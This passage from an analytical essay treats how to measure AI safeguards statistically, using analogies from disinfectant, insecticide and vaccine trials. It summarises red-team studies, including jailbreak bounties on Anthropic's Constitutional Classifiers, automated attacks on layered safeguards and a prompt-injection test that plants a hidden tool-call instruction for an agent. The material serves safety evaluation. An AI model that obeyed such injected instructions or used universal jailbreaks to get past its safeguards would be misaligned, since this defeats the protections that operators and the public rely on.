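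The neutraliser therefore needs its own test. *Evaluation of Sporicidal Disinfectants for the Disinfection of Personal Protective Equipment* tried three neutralising liquids, matched to the disinfectants' ingredients and concentrations, and validated them in three independent experiments before the main study.

A similar error can occur when the judge in a safeguard evaluation is an AI model with its own refusal training. If the judge declines to grade a dangerous answer and the evaluator's software records the missing grade as a failed attack, the judge's refusal adds to the safeguard's measured effect. An evaluator can check for this by giving the judge answers already known to be harmful.

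### Counting survivors or recording pass or fail

Laboratories usually test surface disinfectants with a carrier test, in which they dry microbes onto a small object before treating it. EPA's *Quantitative Method Evaluating Efficacy Antimicrobial test Substances on Soft Surface Textiles* (2023) uses pieces of fabric about a centimetre across. The laboratory puts 10 microlitres of bacteria mixed with artificial dirt on each piece, lets it dry, and then adds 50 microlitres of the product. Control pieces get the same volume of a harmless fluid, such as salt solution, instead of the product. The laboratory then counts the surviving bacteria and reports a log reduction.

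In other carrier tests, which are pass-or-fail, the laboratory puts each treated carrier into broth and records only whether anything grows. One example is the AOAC Use-Dilution Test, which the EPA requests for liquid disinfectants used on hard surfaces. The review *Efficacy of disinfectant-impregnated wipes used for surface disinfection in hospitals* describes the test as fairly easy to run but unable to show how a disinfectant performs in practice.

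Recording only whether each carrier shows growth loses a lot of information when the starting number of cells is high. Suppose each carrier starts with a million cells and the survivors are scattered at random among the carriers. If the average number of survivors per carrier is m, the chance that a carrier has at least one is 1 − e^(−m).

| Log reduction | Average survivors per carrier | Carriers that show growth |
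|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,000 | 100% |
| 5 | 10 | more than 99.9% |
| 6 | 1 | 63% |
| 7 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 8 | 0.01 | 1% |

In a pass-or-fail test, a disinfectant that kills 99.9% of the cells fails on every carrier, just as plain water does. Counting survivors would distinguish the two. But a pass-or-fail test with enough carriers can distinguish a seven-log reduction from an eight-log one, when a count of survivors would usually be zero for both.

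Red teams produce results of both types. The share of attempts that succeed is like a count of survivors. A report of only whether testers broke the safeguard is like the result from a single carrier, and its meaning depends heavily on how many attempts they made. If a thousand testers make ten attempts each, a safeguard that stops 99.9% of attacks will let through about ten of the 10,000.

### Abbott's formula and vaccine efficacy

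In insecticide tests, some mosquitoes die for reasons unrelated to the insecticide, and the laboratory has to correct for them. The standard correction comes from Abbott (1925), in *A method of computing the effectiveness of an insecticide*. Researchers who tested urban insects in Taiwan write it in terms of survival in *Rapid insecticide resistance bioassays for three major urban insects in Taiwan*. With X for the survival rate of the control group and Y for that of the treated group:

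corrected mortality = (X − Y)/X = 1 − Y/X

This is the formula for preventive power, 1 − g/b, with survival in place of attack success. WHO's *Standard operating procedure for testing insecticide susceptibility of adult mosquitoes* (2022) uses the equivalent formula for death rates. If T is the proportion of treated mosquitoes that die and C is the proportion of controls that die, the corrected mortality is (T − C)/(1 − C), which has the same form as Cheng's formula for generative power, with death as the effect. If 10% of the controls and 91% of the treated mosquitoes die, the corrected mortality is (0.91 − 0.10)/0.90 = 0.90 using death rates and 1 − 0.09/0.90 = 0.90 using survival rates.

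WHO's test uses 150 mosquitoes, with at most 25 in each bottle. They spend an hour in bottles coated with insecticide or, for the controls, with the solvent alone. The laboratory counts the dead a day later, or after three days for one slow-acting insecticide. WHO wants nearly all the controls to survive. If fewer than 5% of them die, the laboratory uses the raw death rate. If 5% to 20% die, it applies Abbott's formula, and if more than 20% die, it must discard the test and repeat it.

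Under these rules, a safeguard test with a baseline above 95% would need no correction, one with a baseline between 80% and 95% would need correction, and one with a lower baseline would be rejected. Anthropic's test of Constitutional Classifiers, with a baseline of 86%, would need correction. But the 80% limit shouldn't be applied to safeguards without considering why it is used for mosquitoes. WHO tells laboratories to rear mosquitoes in uncrowded, well-fed conditions so that few die from other causes. A high death rate among controls therefore suggests a handling problem that may also have weakened the treated mosquitoes. A safeguard baseline of 50%, however, can occur without any error in the test, for example because the model knows too little chemistry.

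Vaccine researchers use the same algebra. Vaccine efficacy is one minus the risk ratio, which is the infection rate among vaccinated people divided by the rate among controls. In an ordinary field trial, most controls are never exposed to the pathogen, so researchers need thousands of participants to collect enough infections. In a human challenge trial, researchers deliberately expose volunteers to a pathogen that causes a treatable disease, so a few dozen participants may be enough.

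*Safety and High Level Efficacy of the Combination Malaria Vaccine Regimen* reports such a trial. All six unvaccinated controls developed malaria, compared with 3 of 17 volunteers on one vaccine schedule and 4 of 16 on another. Because every control fell ill, efficacy equals the share of vaccinated volunteers who stayed well, which was 82.4% for the first schedule and 75% for the second. Fourteen of the protected volunteers agreed to be exposed again. Two of them fell ill, as did all five controls, so protection at one exposure did not guarantee protection at the next.

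The published 95% interval for the first schedule is 64% to 100%. The usual large-sample formula gives this range for 14 successes out of 17 alone, so the interval seems to treat the controls' infection rate as exactly 100%. Six infections in six controls are weak evidence for that. The true rate could be as low as 61%, by the same calculation that gave a lower bound of 97% for 100 out of 100, and this would reduce the efficacy to about 71%. *Heterologous protection against malaria by a simple chemoattenuated PfSPZ vaccine regimen* reports a similar trial in which 5 of 5 controls and 3 of 13 vaccinated volunteers were infected, and gives an efficacy of 77% with an interval from 13% to 95%. That much wider interval is probably more realistic for a group of five controls. Safeguard evaluators can avoid this problem by sending another hundred requests to a helpful-only model, which costs little.

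Efficacy is harder to estimate when some controls escape infection than when the control group is small but everyone in it is infected. In the trials reported in *Multi-Dose Priming Regimens of PfSPZ Vaccine*, only 13 of 19 controls became infected. On the most successful schedule, 14 of 21 vaccinated volunteers showed no parasites. If every control had been infected, the efficacy would have been 67%, but because nearly a third escaped, it was 51%. On another schedule, 10 of 17 volunteers stayed free of parasites, an efficacy of 40% that the researchers could not distinguish from chance.

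### Overwhelming attacks

All these calculations assume that a treatment works in a fixed share of cases. Toxicologists often use a different model, in which each organism has its own tolerance and dies when the dose exceeds it. Bliss (1935) showed how to calculate the curve relating dose to deaths and turn it into a straight line, using the normal distribution (bell curve) to describe how tolerance varies.

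The model applies to safeguards if attacks vary in strength and each succeeds when its strength exceeds the model's resistance. The safeguard then raises the resistance by a certain amount. Measure strength in standard deviations, the usual unit of spread on a bell curve, and write Φ(z) for the share of the curve that lies below z. If the average attack exceeds the unprotected model's resistance by z and the safeguard adds d, the two success rates are:

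b = Φ(z) and g = Φ(z − d)

The table shows the effect of one safeguard, with d equal to 1, on attacks of different strength.

| Baseline | Guarded rate | Preventive power |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 98.2% | 0.02 |
| 99% | 90.8% | 0.08 |
| 90% | 61.1% | 0.32 |
| 50% | 15.9% | 0.68 |
| 10% | 1.1% | 0.89 |

The safeguard adds the same resistance in every row, yet its preventive power ranges from 0.02 to 0.89. An evaluator who tested it only against attacks with a baseline of 99.9% would conclude that it was nearly worthless. If attacks work this way, a baseline near 100% is the worst one for measuring prevention, whereas Cheng's analysis implies that it is the best.

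An experiment on macaques shows that the problem occurs in practice. *Adenovirus prime, Env protein boost vaccine protects against neutralization-resistant SIVsmE660 variants* (Keele, Li and colleagues, 2017) reports tests of two vaccines against SIV, the monkey relative of HIV. One group of animals received a low dose of virus every week for up to 12 weeks. Another received a single dose 1,000 times as high. The table gives the number infected, with the preventive power calculated from it in brackets.

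| | Unvaccinated | Basic vaccine | Vaccine with protein booster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly low doses | 10 of 12 | 3 of 12 (0.70) | 2 of 12 (0.80) |
| One high dose | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 (0.20) | 6 of 10 (0.40) |

The groups are small, and the basic vaccine's effect at the high dose was not statistically significant. Still, both vaccines did much worse against the high dose than against twelve weak exposures, although the control infection rate was already 83% after the weak exposures and rose only to 100% at the high dose. A vaccine's protection therefore depends on what kind of exposure produced the high control infection rate, and the baseline alone doesn't show that.

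Keele and colleagues also counted how many distinct variants of the virus established themselves in each animal. After the high dose, the average was 6.7 in the controls, 2.7 with the basic vaccine and 1.3 with the booster. By that measure, the vaccines stopped about 60% and 81% of the variants, close to their performance against low doses. An animal counts as infected if even one variant gets through, so the high-dose test resembles a pass-or-fail carrier test with too many cells on the carrier. The vaccines may have stopped a fairly steady share of the variants while the number of variants grew, which would explain the high-dose result without a threshold.

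The results of another macaque experiment look more like a threshold. In *Cooperation Between Systemic and Mucosal Antibodies Induced by Virosomal Vaccines*, a vaccine appeared to protect most animals through seven exposures to the virus. The researchers then raised the dose by 50%, and a week later five previously uninfected animals in the vaccinated group had the virus. They hypothesize that the vaccine acts like a dam, which holds until the water rises above it. But the animals had also been through more exposures by then, and the vaccine may have been wearing off.

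Many HIV researchers now prefer repeated low doses of virus. *Rapid, repeated, low-dose challenges with SIVmac239 infect animals* (Greene, Weiler and colleagues, 2014) describes these as closer to sexual transmission than the high doses that guarantee infection at the first attempt. Keele and colleagues say it is still unclear whether high or low doses better predict how well a vaccine will work in people.

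### How far the objection applies to safeguards

Under the threshold model, the preventive power of 0.02 is correct for attacks that strong but hard to generalise to attacks of other strengths. In Cheng's terms, the model breaks the assumption of independent influence, because the safeguard's chance of stopping an attack depends on the attack's strength.

Safeguard evaluations also usually reach the 100% ceiling for a different reason than the high-dose macaque test did. Every control macaque became infected because the dose was enormous, whereas a helpful-only model reaches 100% compliance even with plain requests. The attacks in a safeguard evaluation may therefore all have been weak, in which case the measured preventive power would be too high for serious attackers. This is the opposite of the objection to high-dose tests, which is that they can make protection look too low.

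The threshold model also applies to the invented evaluation. If the baseline were exactly 100%, z would be infinite and the safeguard's shift would have no definite value. But 100 successes in a row are consistent with a baseline as low as 97%, which is 1.9 standard deviations above the midpoint of the curve. Since the guarded rate of 8% is 1.4 standard deviations below the midpoint, the safeguard added at least about 3.3 standard deviations of resistance, and perhaps far more, ignoring sampling error in the guarded rate. Against attacks that would succeed half the time on the unprotected model, a shift of 3.3 would stop 99.9% of the successes instead of 92%.

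Two success rates are not enough to tell whether a constant share or a constant shift is the better description. That depends on how the safeguard works. An account ban that catches a random 92% of attackers, regardless of skill, would fit Cheng's formula. A classifier that gives each request a danger score and blocks those above a cut-off looks more like a threshold, because a better disguise lowers the score.

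### Varying the dose

Laboratories can address this problem by testing at several doses and reporting the whole curve. CDC, the US public health agency, lists the ease of trying different concentrations as a major advantage of its own mosquito test. Its manual also defines a diagnostic dose, the amount of insecticide that kills all susceptible mosquitoes within a set time, which is lower than the dose in commercial products. As resistance develops, some mosquitoes will survive the test while the products still work in the field, which gives early warning. An AI developer could similarly run red-team attacks against a deliberately weakened classifier that blocks only the most suspicious requests. Attacks that began to succeed against it would show how much margin the production version had left.

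Another reason to measure several points is that a higher dose of an agent can work less well. CLSI describes a "paradoxical effect" in which more bacteria survive as the drug's concentration rises beyond the MBC, apparently because a high concentration of penicillin slows the bacterial growth it depends on to kill.

In insecticide tests the dose belongs to the treatment. For the threshold objection, the dose that matters is on the attacking side, like the amount of virus in a challenge trial. Several quantities could serve as that dose in a safeguard test:

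- the time that a tester may spend on each request
- the number of attempts allowed
- the computing budget of an automated attack program
- the testers' skill, or how much they know about the safeguard.

Time is probably the most useful of these, because evaluators can measure it for any human team and readers can understand it. *The Calculation of the Time-mortality Curve*, a companion to Bliss's paper, provides a precedent by extending his approach from dose to survival time, on the ground that the two curves have a similar shape for most multicellular organisms. Skill is harder to put on a scale, but evaluators could at least report results for novices and experts separately.

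Suppose a red team may spend up to 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 hours on each request, and the helpful-only model complies from the start.

| Hours per request | Baseline | Guarded rate | Preventive power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 1% | 0.99 |
| 10 | 100% | 8% | 0.92 |
| 100 | 100% | 31% | 0.69 |
| 1,000 | 100% | 67% | 0.33 |

The 92% from the invented evaluation is now one point on a curve. In these made-up figures, each tenfold increase in time raises the guarded rate by about 0.92 standard deviations on the bell curve, so the points form a straight line after Bliss's transformation. The line crosses 50% at roughly 340 hours, the equivalent of the median effective dose in pharmacology. A developer could compare two safeguards by this time even though the baseline stays near 100%. If a new classifier raised it to 3,400 hours, attackers would need ten times as long for a 50% chance of success.

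Expert testers are expensive, so few evaluators could pay for 1,000 hours of their time on each of 100 requests. Evaluators could still report results at two or three levels of effort, which would show whether preventive power falls quickly as attackers work harder. They should be cautious about extrapolating beyond the longest time tested, because a single discovery, such as a new way to disguise requests, could make attackers' success rate jump.

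### Where the analogy fails

Some microbes may survive a disinfectant test because of their condition or their genes, but they cannot work out why others died and try something else. Persisters are an extreme case, since CLSI reports that they are just as susceptible as the original strain when laboratories test them again, and no larger share survives. By contrast, an attack that beats a classifier is more likely to beat it again, and the tester who wrote it has learned something about the classifier's weaknesses.

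Populations of microbes and insects adapt through selection. In the SIV stock that Keele and colleagues used, 21% of the viruses had a form that resists antibodies. Of the variants that infected vaccinated animals, about 70% did. A red team can make a comparable shift within an afternoon by dropping the prompts that failed and rewriting those that nearly worked. Measuring preventive power with a fixed list of prompts is therefore likely to overestimate it for attackers who can revise theirs.

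Disinfectant laboratories also work with much larger samples than red teams do. A laboratory can start with a million cells from a pure culture and show a five-log reduction in one tube. A red team with 100 attempts can measure a reduction of two logs at most, because one success in 100 is the lowest rate above zero that it can observe. What it can conclude from no successes is a separate problem. It would need 1,000 attempts to expect one success against a safeguard that stops 99.9% of attacks. Insecticide and vaccine researchers work with samples closer in size to a red team's, such as 150 mosquitoes or 39 volunteers, so their statistical methods are a better model for safeguard evaluators than those of disinfectant laboratories. Red-team attempts also differ from one another far more than cells from a single culture do.

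A working jailbreak can also be copied, so success can spread even when the safeguard stays the same. Surviving bacteria multiply too, but the descendants of a persister are no harder to kill than the original strain, so the next application of disinfectant should work about as well as the last. Suppose a red team tries 100 methods and 99 fail, but one is a universal jailbreak, a reusable method that gets a model to answer nearly all harmful requests of a given kind. The guarded rate is 1% and the log reduction is 2, which would be a respectable result for a disinfectant. Once somebody posts the working method online, every attacker can use it, and the log reduction against those attackers is close to zero until the developer blocks it.

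## What does it show when no attack succeeds against the safeguard?

If none of 100 attacks gets past a safeguard, the usual formulas give a guarded rate of 0%, a preventive power of 100% and an infinite log reduction. None of these is believable, because a safeguard that lets through one attack in 500 would still block all 100 in 82% of such tests. A test with no successful attacks does provide an upper limit on the guarded rate, which depends on how many attempts the red team made.

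### The rule of three

Let g be the true guarded rate and n the number of independent attempts. Each attempt fails with probability 1 − g, so all n fail with probability (1 − g)^n. To find the highest rate that remains reasonably compatible with a clean result, set that probability to 5%, as for the baseline of 100 out of 100:

(1 − g)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − g) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When g is small, ln(1 − g) is almost exactly −g, and therefore:

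g ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. Hanley and Lippman-Hand's 1983 article *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* explained it to doctors. The table applies the rule to a safeguard whose baseline is 100%.

| Attempts, none successful | Guarded rate below | Preventive power at least | Log reduction at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 90.5% | 1.0 |
| 100 | 3% | 97% | 1.5 |
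| 300 | 1% | 99% | 2 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 99.9% | 3 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 99.99% | 4 |

Demonstrating each further log of protection takes ten times as many attempts. If one developer reports no successes in 100 attempts and another reports none in 3,000, the second's upper limit on the attack success rate is thirty times lower, but the two safeguards could be identical. One success in 300 attempts, instead of none, raises the upper limit only from 1% to about 1.6%.

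### How much a clean result should change someone's mind

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates whether finding no successful attacks favours one of two hypotheses about how often a model produces harmful output. The paper is a preprint from APIsec Research Labs, a security company's research group. Kaur does not claim that the mathematics is new, and readers can check the results with a calculator.

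Suppose the model produces harmful output either on 0.1% of prompts or, if it is safer, on 0.05%. The likelihood ratio is the probability of a clean result under the more dangerous hypothesis divided by its probability under the safer one. Kaur calculates it for 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, a widely used public set of harmful requests:

(0.999 / 0.9995)^520 ≈ 0.77

The more dangerous model would pass the whole test 59% of the time and the safer one 77% of the time. The ratio of these pass rates is 0.77, which makes a pass very weak evidence, since a ratio of 1 would be no evidence at all. Someone who initially thought the two equally likely should still give the more dangerous one a probability of about 44% after a pass.

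Kaur defines an evaluation's evidential ceiling as the largest factor by which one result can shift the odds within a fixed testing budget. For evidence of safety, the best possible result is a clean one on the largest affordable test. Let p be the higher of the two harm rates, r the lower rate as a fraction of p, and τ the likelihood ratio that the evaluator wants to reach. The number of prompts needed is roughly:

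n ≈ −ln τ / (p × (1 − r))

Kaur takes 100,000 independent trials as the most anyone could feasibly run. If the model passes every prompt in that many trials, the result halves the odds (τ = 0.5) that the rate is p rather than half of p (r = 0.5) only if p is at least 0.693/50,000, or about 1.4 in 100,000. If p is lower, no feasible benchmark is large enough to do this. Kaur argues that current evidence does not rule out rates this low for catastrophic misuse, but does not claim that any particular kind is this rare.

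Halving the odds is also a weak standard. In Kaur's example, a regulator starts from even odds and considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay. That regulator needs a likelihood ratio of 0.01. The test would take about 900 prompts if the rate in question is 1%, 9,200 if it is 0.1% and 92,000 if it is 0.01%.

Much of the preprint defends benchmarks against critics who think them nearly worthless. At a harm rate of 1%, a clean result on 520 prompts has a likelihood ratio of about 0.07, which is substantial evidence for the safer of the two models being compared. Kaur adds that a clean result carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a single observed failure. This is less striking than it sounds, because a single failure is also evidence for the safer model. In 520 prompts, the more dangerous model would produce about five failures and the safer one between two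 and three.

### What counts as one attempt

The rule of three and Kaur's formula both assume independent trials. Benchmark prompts often aren't independent because they come in families written from the same template. The usual correction divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average family size and ρ is the correlation within a family. If 300 attempts consist of 12 families of 25, with a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. The test is then equivalent to about 88 independent attempts, and the claim of 99% prevention falls to about 97%. Kaur describes the correction as rough, but it does move the estimate in the right direction.

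The problem is worse with human red teams. When a tester revises each attack based on how the last one went, Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial. If three experts each try a hundred prompts this way and all fail, n is 3, not 300. The exact upper limit on the share of such experts who would succeed is then 63%, which barely narrows the range of possible values.

A single failed campaign can still be strong evidence for a safeguard if the red team breaks weak safeguards much more often than strong ones. In one of Kaur's illustrations, a team breaks 90% of weak safeguards and 10% of strong ones, so one failed campaign multiplies the odds that the safeguard is strong by nine. A team that breaks 90% of weak safeguards and 85% of strong ones would need more than five failed campaigns to shift the odds as much.

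Evaluators rarely know these percentages. Kaur recommends measuring the first with a positive control, a model already known to have the dangerous capability. Developers often build such models, Kaur observes, but almost never report how often their red teams succeed against them. A helpful-only model is a poor control for testing a safeguard, because even someone with no skill would succeed against it. A safeguard with a known weakness would be better. If the red team can't find that weakness, its failure against the real safeguard is little evidence that the safeguard works.

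### The judge as the limit of detection

The judge's errors limit how large a log reduction an evaluation can measure, much as a chemical test has a limit of detection, below which it can't distinguish a small amount of a substance from none. Suppose the judge wrongly marks 0.5% of failed attacks as successes. Even if the safeguard stops everything, the evaluator will record a guarded rate of about 0.5%. With an unguarded rate near 1, the measured log reduction is then about log₁₀(1/0.005), or 2.3. Running more attempts doesn't raise this limit, so a safeguard with a true log reduction of 4 will look almost the same as one with a log reduction of 6.

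Epidemiologists have the same difficulty when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test, and they correct for it with a formula named after Rogan and Gladen. It needs two properties of the judge. Sensitivity is the share of real successes that the judge marks as successes, and specificity is the share of real failures that it marks as failures. If t is the true success rate, the observed rate o is:

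o = sensitivity × t + (1 − specificity) × (1 − t)

Solving for t gives the correction:

t = (o + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.99, and the true success rates are 100% without the safeguard and 2% with it. The measured rate will be 95% without the safeguard and 0.95 × 0.02 + 0.01 × 0.98, or about 2.9%, with it. The estimated preventive power is then 1 − 0.029/0.95, or about 0.97, when the true value is 0.98. This error makes the safeguard appear to let through about 50% more attacks than it really does. Applying the correction to the two measured rates recovers 100% and 2%.

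False positives cause all of this error. With perfect specificity, the observed rates would be 95% and 1.9%, and their ratio would still be 0.02. Missed successes don't change the ratio as long as the judge misses the same share in both arms, but they do matter when the judge records no successes against the safeguard. If the judge catches only 69% of real successes, recording none in 300 attempts limits the true guarded rate to about 1.4% instead of 1%.

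That sensitivity of 69% comes from an AI judge that Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) used in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* to grade attacks on two open models. When they had it grade the same answer twice, its verdicts on whether the attack had succeeded differed in 4.7% of 6,474 pairs. One of the researchers also labelled 618 answers without seeing the judge's verdicts. The judge had flagged 342 of the 494 answers that the researcher considered harmful, and 60 of the 124 that the researcher considered harmless. Most of the 618 were answers that the judge had found difficult, so it would probably do much better on ordinary ones. Even so, an evaluator who wants to demonstrate three logs needs a judge with a false-positive rate below 0.1%, and these results don't suggest that such a judge is easy to find.

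The judge also refused to grade 240 of 8,003 answers. A second AI judge graded all 240 and found 167 harmful. If the researchers had counted the first judge's refusals as failed attacks, they would have understated attack success by 7 to 9 percentage points for most of the safeguards.

The rule of three also applies to testing a judge's accuracy. To show that its false-positive rate is below 0.01%, an evaluator would have to test it on about 30,000 harmless answers without a single mistake. It takes less work to have experts reread the answers the judge flags, which would be about 150 for 30,000 attempts and a false-positive rate of 0.5%. Missed successes are harder to find because they are among the other 29,850 answers. An expert who reads 300 of those at random and finds nothing harmful has shown only that fewer than 1% are harmful, so there could still be nearly 300 successes. The evaluator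 therefore needs to measure the judge's sensitivity separately, on answers already known to be harmful.

### Multiplying the effects of several layers

Testing combined safeguards one layer at a time would get round these limits if the layers failed independently. If each of two layers let through 1% of attacks, both would fail on 0.01%, and an evaluator could claim four logs from two tests of 300 attempts instead of one test of 30,000.

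The saving depends on how the failures are related. If g₁ and g₂ are the shares of attacks that each layer lets through, and ρ is the correlation between their failures on the same attacks, the share that passes both is:

g₁ × g₂ + ρ × √(g₁(1 − g₁) × g₂(1 − g₂))

With g₁ and g₂ both at 1% and a correlation of only 0.1, the combined rate is 0.11%, eleven times the product, and the reduction falls from four logs to about three. An evaluator who wants to multiply the rates therefore has to know the correlation precisely. Estimating it requires attacks that beat the layers, which a clean result lacks. If one layer stops every attack in the test, its record is constant and the correlation is undefined (0/0).

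Alotaibi and Ahmed tested one safeguard that stopped nearly every attack. They placed seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small open model, and ran an automated attack on 100 harmful requests three times. Without safeguards, 74% of the attacks succeeded. Six of the safeguards, tested one at a time, made little difference and let through between 65% and 75%. The seventh, a guard model that classifies prompts and answers, let through 3%. Its failures had correlations of between 0.01 and 0.11 with those of the other six. These low correlations don't show that the guard complements the others, because it failed too rarely to correlate strongly with any of them.

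The guard let through about 1% on Llama-2, which refuses more readily. Alotaibi and Ahmed compared the guard's failures across repeated runs of the same attack and obtained correlations of −0.01, −0.01 and 0.70. Every correlation could still be computed, but these three are useless as measurements. They conclude that this kind of analysis is informative only when defences are weak, and they leave the problem open.

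The researchers could test composition properly only after removing the guard. Attacks got through the six assembled layers on Vicuna 57% of the time. The researchers would have predicted 47% from individual tests of each layer, counting only requests on which all six had failed. Multiplying the six raw success rates gives a far worse prediction, 14%, because it counts attacks that would have failed anyway as stopped by the layers. Dividing each rate by the 74% baseline, multiplying the results and then multiplying by the baseline once gives 64%, which is closer, but errors in the six rates compound and the agreement may be luck. With a baseline of 100%, the two ways of multiplying would give the same answer, so saturation at least removes this source of confusion.

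All seven layers together stopped 300 of 300 attacks on Llama-2. Alotaibi and Ahmed report this as finding no successful attack within their search budget, "not as a measured zero". Their caution is justified because only 14.7% of attacks on Llama-2 succeeded without any safeguard. Even if the 300 attempts had been independent, the result would support a preventive power of 93%, not 99%. They were not fully independent, because they were three runs over the same 100 requests.

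In the original test on Vicuna, 3% of attacks got past the guard, with a 95% interval of 1.6% to 5.6%. With a different automated method and about a thirtieth of the search effort, 19% got past it. The 95% interval covers only sampling error for one method of attack, as does the upper limit that the rule of three gives when no attack succeeds.

### A bounty with no winner, and a challenge with one

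*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-documented human red-teaming exercise in this field in which no attack succeeded. Anthropic and HackerOne, a bug bounty company, invited 405 people to attack a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet protected by Anthropic's classifiers, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Participants had to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear matters. An answer counted if an AI judge scored it at least half as high as answers from a helpful-only model. About 183 people took part actively and submitted 113 reports, none of which answered all ten questions.

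The upper limit depends on what one divides by:

- Zero out of 113 reports puts the share of such reports that contain a universal jailbreak below 2.6%.
- Zero out of 183 active participants puts the share of such people who would find one below 1.6%.
- The researchers estimate the total effort at 4,720 hours. Zero in that time puts the rate of discovery below one per 1,600 hours or so, by the same rule of three with hours in place of attempts.

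The estimate of hours is uncertain (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417) and relies on participants' own reports, though it looks the most impressive. Counting participants fits Kaur's advice best, because each participant's attempts built on one another.

A limit of 1.6% is not very reassuring for a model with many users, and a public challenge soon confirmed this. It ran from 3 to 10 February 2025, with eight questions. According to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*, 339 participants had more than 300,000 chats with the model. Four teams passed all eight levels and shared $55,000. HackerOne reports that one used a universal jailbreak, another used a "borderline-universal" one, and two used several separate jailbreaks. This is statistically consistent with the earlier result, because a success rate of 1.6% among 339 people would have produced about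 five universal jailbreaks.

The earlier zero also depended on what the researchers counted as a success. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) was disappointed that the target was a single universal jailbreak, since one that worked on only some of the questions would still reveal worrying gaps. Nine reports included answers to more than six of the ten questions, and more than 30 included an answer to the easiest one. Sharma and colleagues defend their choice by arguing that a non-expert would need reliable, detailed help at nearly every step of a complex process. Their argument is reasonable for that threat, but an attacker who already has most of the knowledge may need only one answer.

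They also excluded a report that at first appeared to contain a universal jailbreak. The attack had worked because an implementation error let some text through after the classifier had flagged it. Excluding the report makes sense in a study of the classifier, but in an evaluation of the whole deployed system, the number of universal jailbreaks would have been one.

The researchers thought many of the highest-scoring reports had exploited the judge's grading more than they had defeated the classifiers. When Sharma and colleagues ran a random tenth of the bounty prompts on other versions of the model, only about 16% succeeded on the helpful-only version, probably because participants had changed the meaning of the questions. With both classifiers in place, 0.5% succeeded. Assuming a saturated baseline would give a preventive power of 99.5%, or 2.3 logs, but the measured baseline gives 97%,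 or 1.5 logs.

### Counting discoveries per query

After the challenge, in May 2025, Anthropic moved its bounty to Claude Opus 4. It also began accepting reports of universal jailbreaks that people had found on public forums, as it announced in an update to *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*.

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report results for four successive designs. They count "high-risk vulnerabilities", meaning attacks that answer more than five of eight questions at half the detail of an unprotected model, and divide by the number of queries the red teams sent. The red teams found at least one in every campaign, because the bar is lower than for a universal jailbreak. The table gives exact 95% intervals for the counts, calculated as if discoveries were independent.

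| Design | Queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 100,000 queries | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | 1.0 to 3.2 |
| One classifier that reads prompt and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | 0.1 to 3.2 |
| Cheap classifier that passes suspicious cases to a better one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | 0.3 to 2.1 |
| Production system | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.01 to 2.8 |

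The production system has the lowest discovery rate, and Cunningham and colleagues call it the most robust of the four. It may well be, but one discovery is weak evidence. If the system were no better than the oldest design, its 198,000 queries would have produced between three and four discoveries on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none.

Converting one discovery in 198,000 queries into a log reduction of 5.3 would also be a mistake, because the queries were steps in far fewer campaigns. Those campaigns took about 1,736 hours in total, and the person who made the discovery spent 30 hours on it. The campaigns also differed, because Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, raised the top reward and gave participants more information about the grading between the second design and the third. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova et al., 2026) examines when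 attack success rates count as measurements of a system's safety and, by Kaur's account, concludes that the conditions for comparing systems are rarely met.

A universal jailbreak here had to get answers to all eight questions. Participants in the bounty found four against the oldest design, one against the next, and none against either of the last two. Finding none in 569,000 queries against the third design would put the rate below about one in 190,000. But Cunningham and colleagues disclose in a footnote that experts outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for that design, with substantial effort and automated tools. The limit therefore applies only to the people who entered the bounty.

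## What can be measured when the safeguard is also broken every time?

If every attack eventually succeeds both with and without a safeguard, the formula for preventive power gives 1 − 1/1, or 0. This is correct in that every attacker got the harmful output, but it doesn't account for delay. The unprotected model may have complied at once, while the protected one took a day to break. To measure that difference, evaluators have to record how many attempts or how much time each success took.

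### How repetition creates a second ceiling

The guarded rate can reach 100% even if the safeguard stops most attempts, because attackers can try again. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

The invented safeguard lets through 8% of single attempts, so an attacker's chance of succeeding at least once is 57% in ten attempts, 81% in 20 and 98.5% in 50. With a baseline of 100%, preventive power therefore falls from 0.92 for one attempt to 0.43 for ten, 0.19 for 20 and 0.015 for 50. An evaluator who allowed 50 attempts per request and recorded only whether any of them worked would see success rates at or near 100% both with and without the safeguard.

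In *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar (2026) studied prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material read by an AI agent, a model that uses tools such as email and databases. They gave Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, a summarising task with a hidden instruction to make a particular tool call, and worded the instruction in six different ways. In half of the tests, the prompt also contained a guardrail, a passage meant to make the model resist such instructions. The model followed the hidden instruction in 20 of 144 attempts without the guardrail and 18 of 144 with it. This gives a preventive power of 0.10, but a difference that small could easily be chance.

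Those counts are measurements, although the researchers had to reconstruct them from printed percentages because they had not kept the raw log. Their figures for ten attempts, 99.8% success without the guardrail and 99.5% with it, come from a simulation. They took the most effective of the six wordings, which the model had obeyed 12 times out of 24 without the guardrail and 11 out of 24 with it, and used those rates, with their uncertainty, to simulate an agent that an attacker could target repeatedly.

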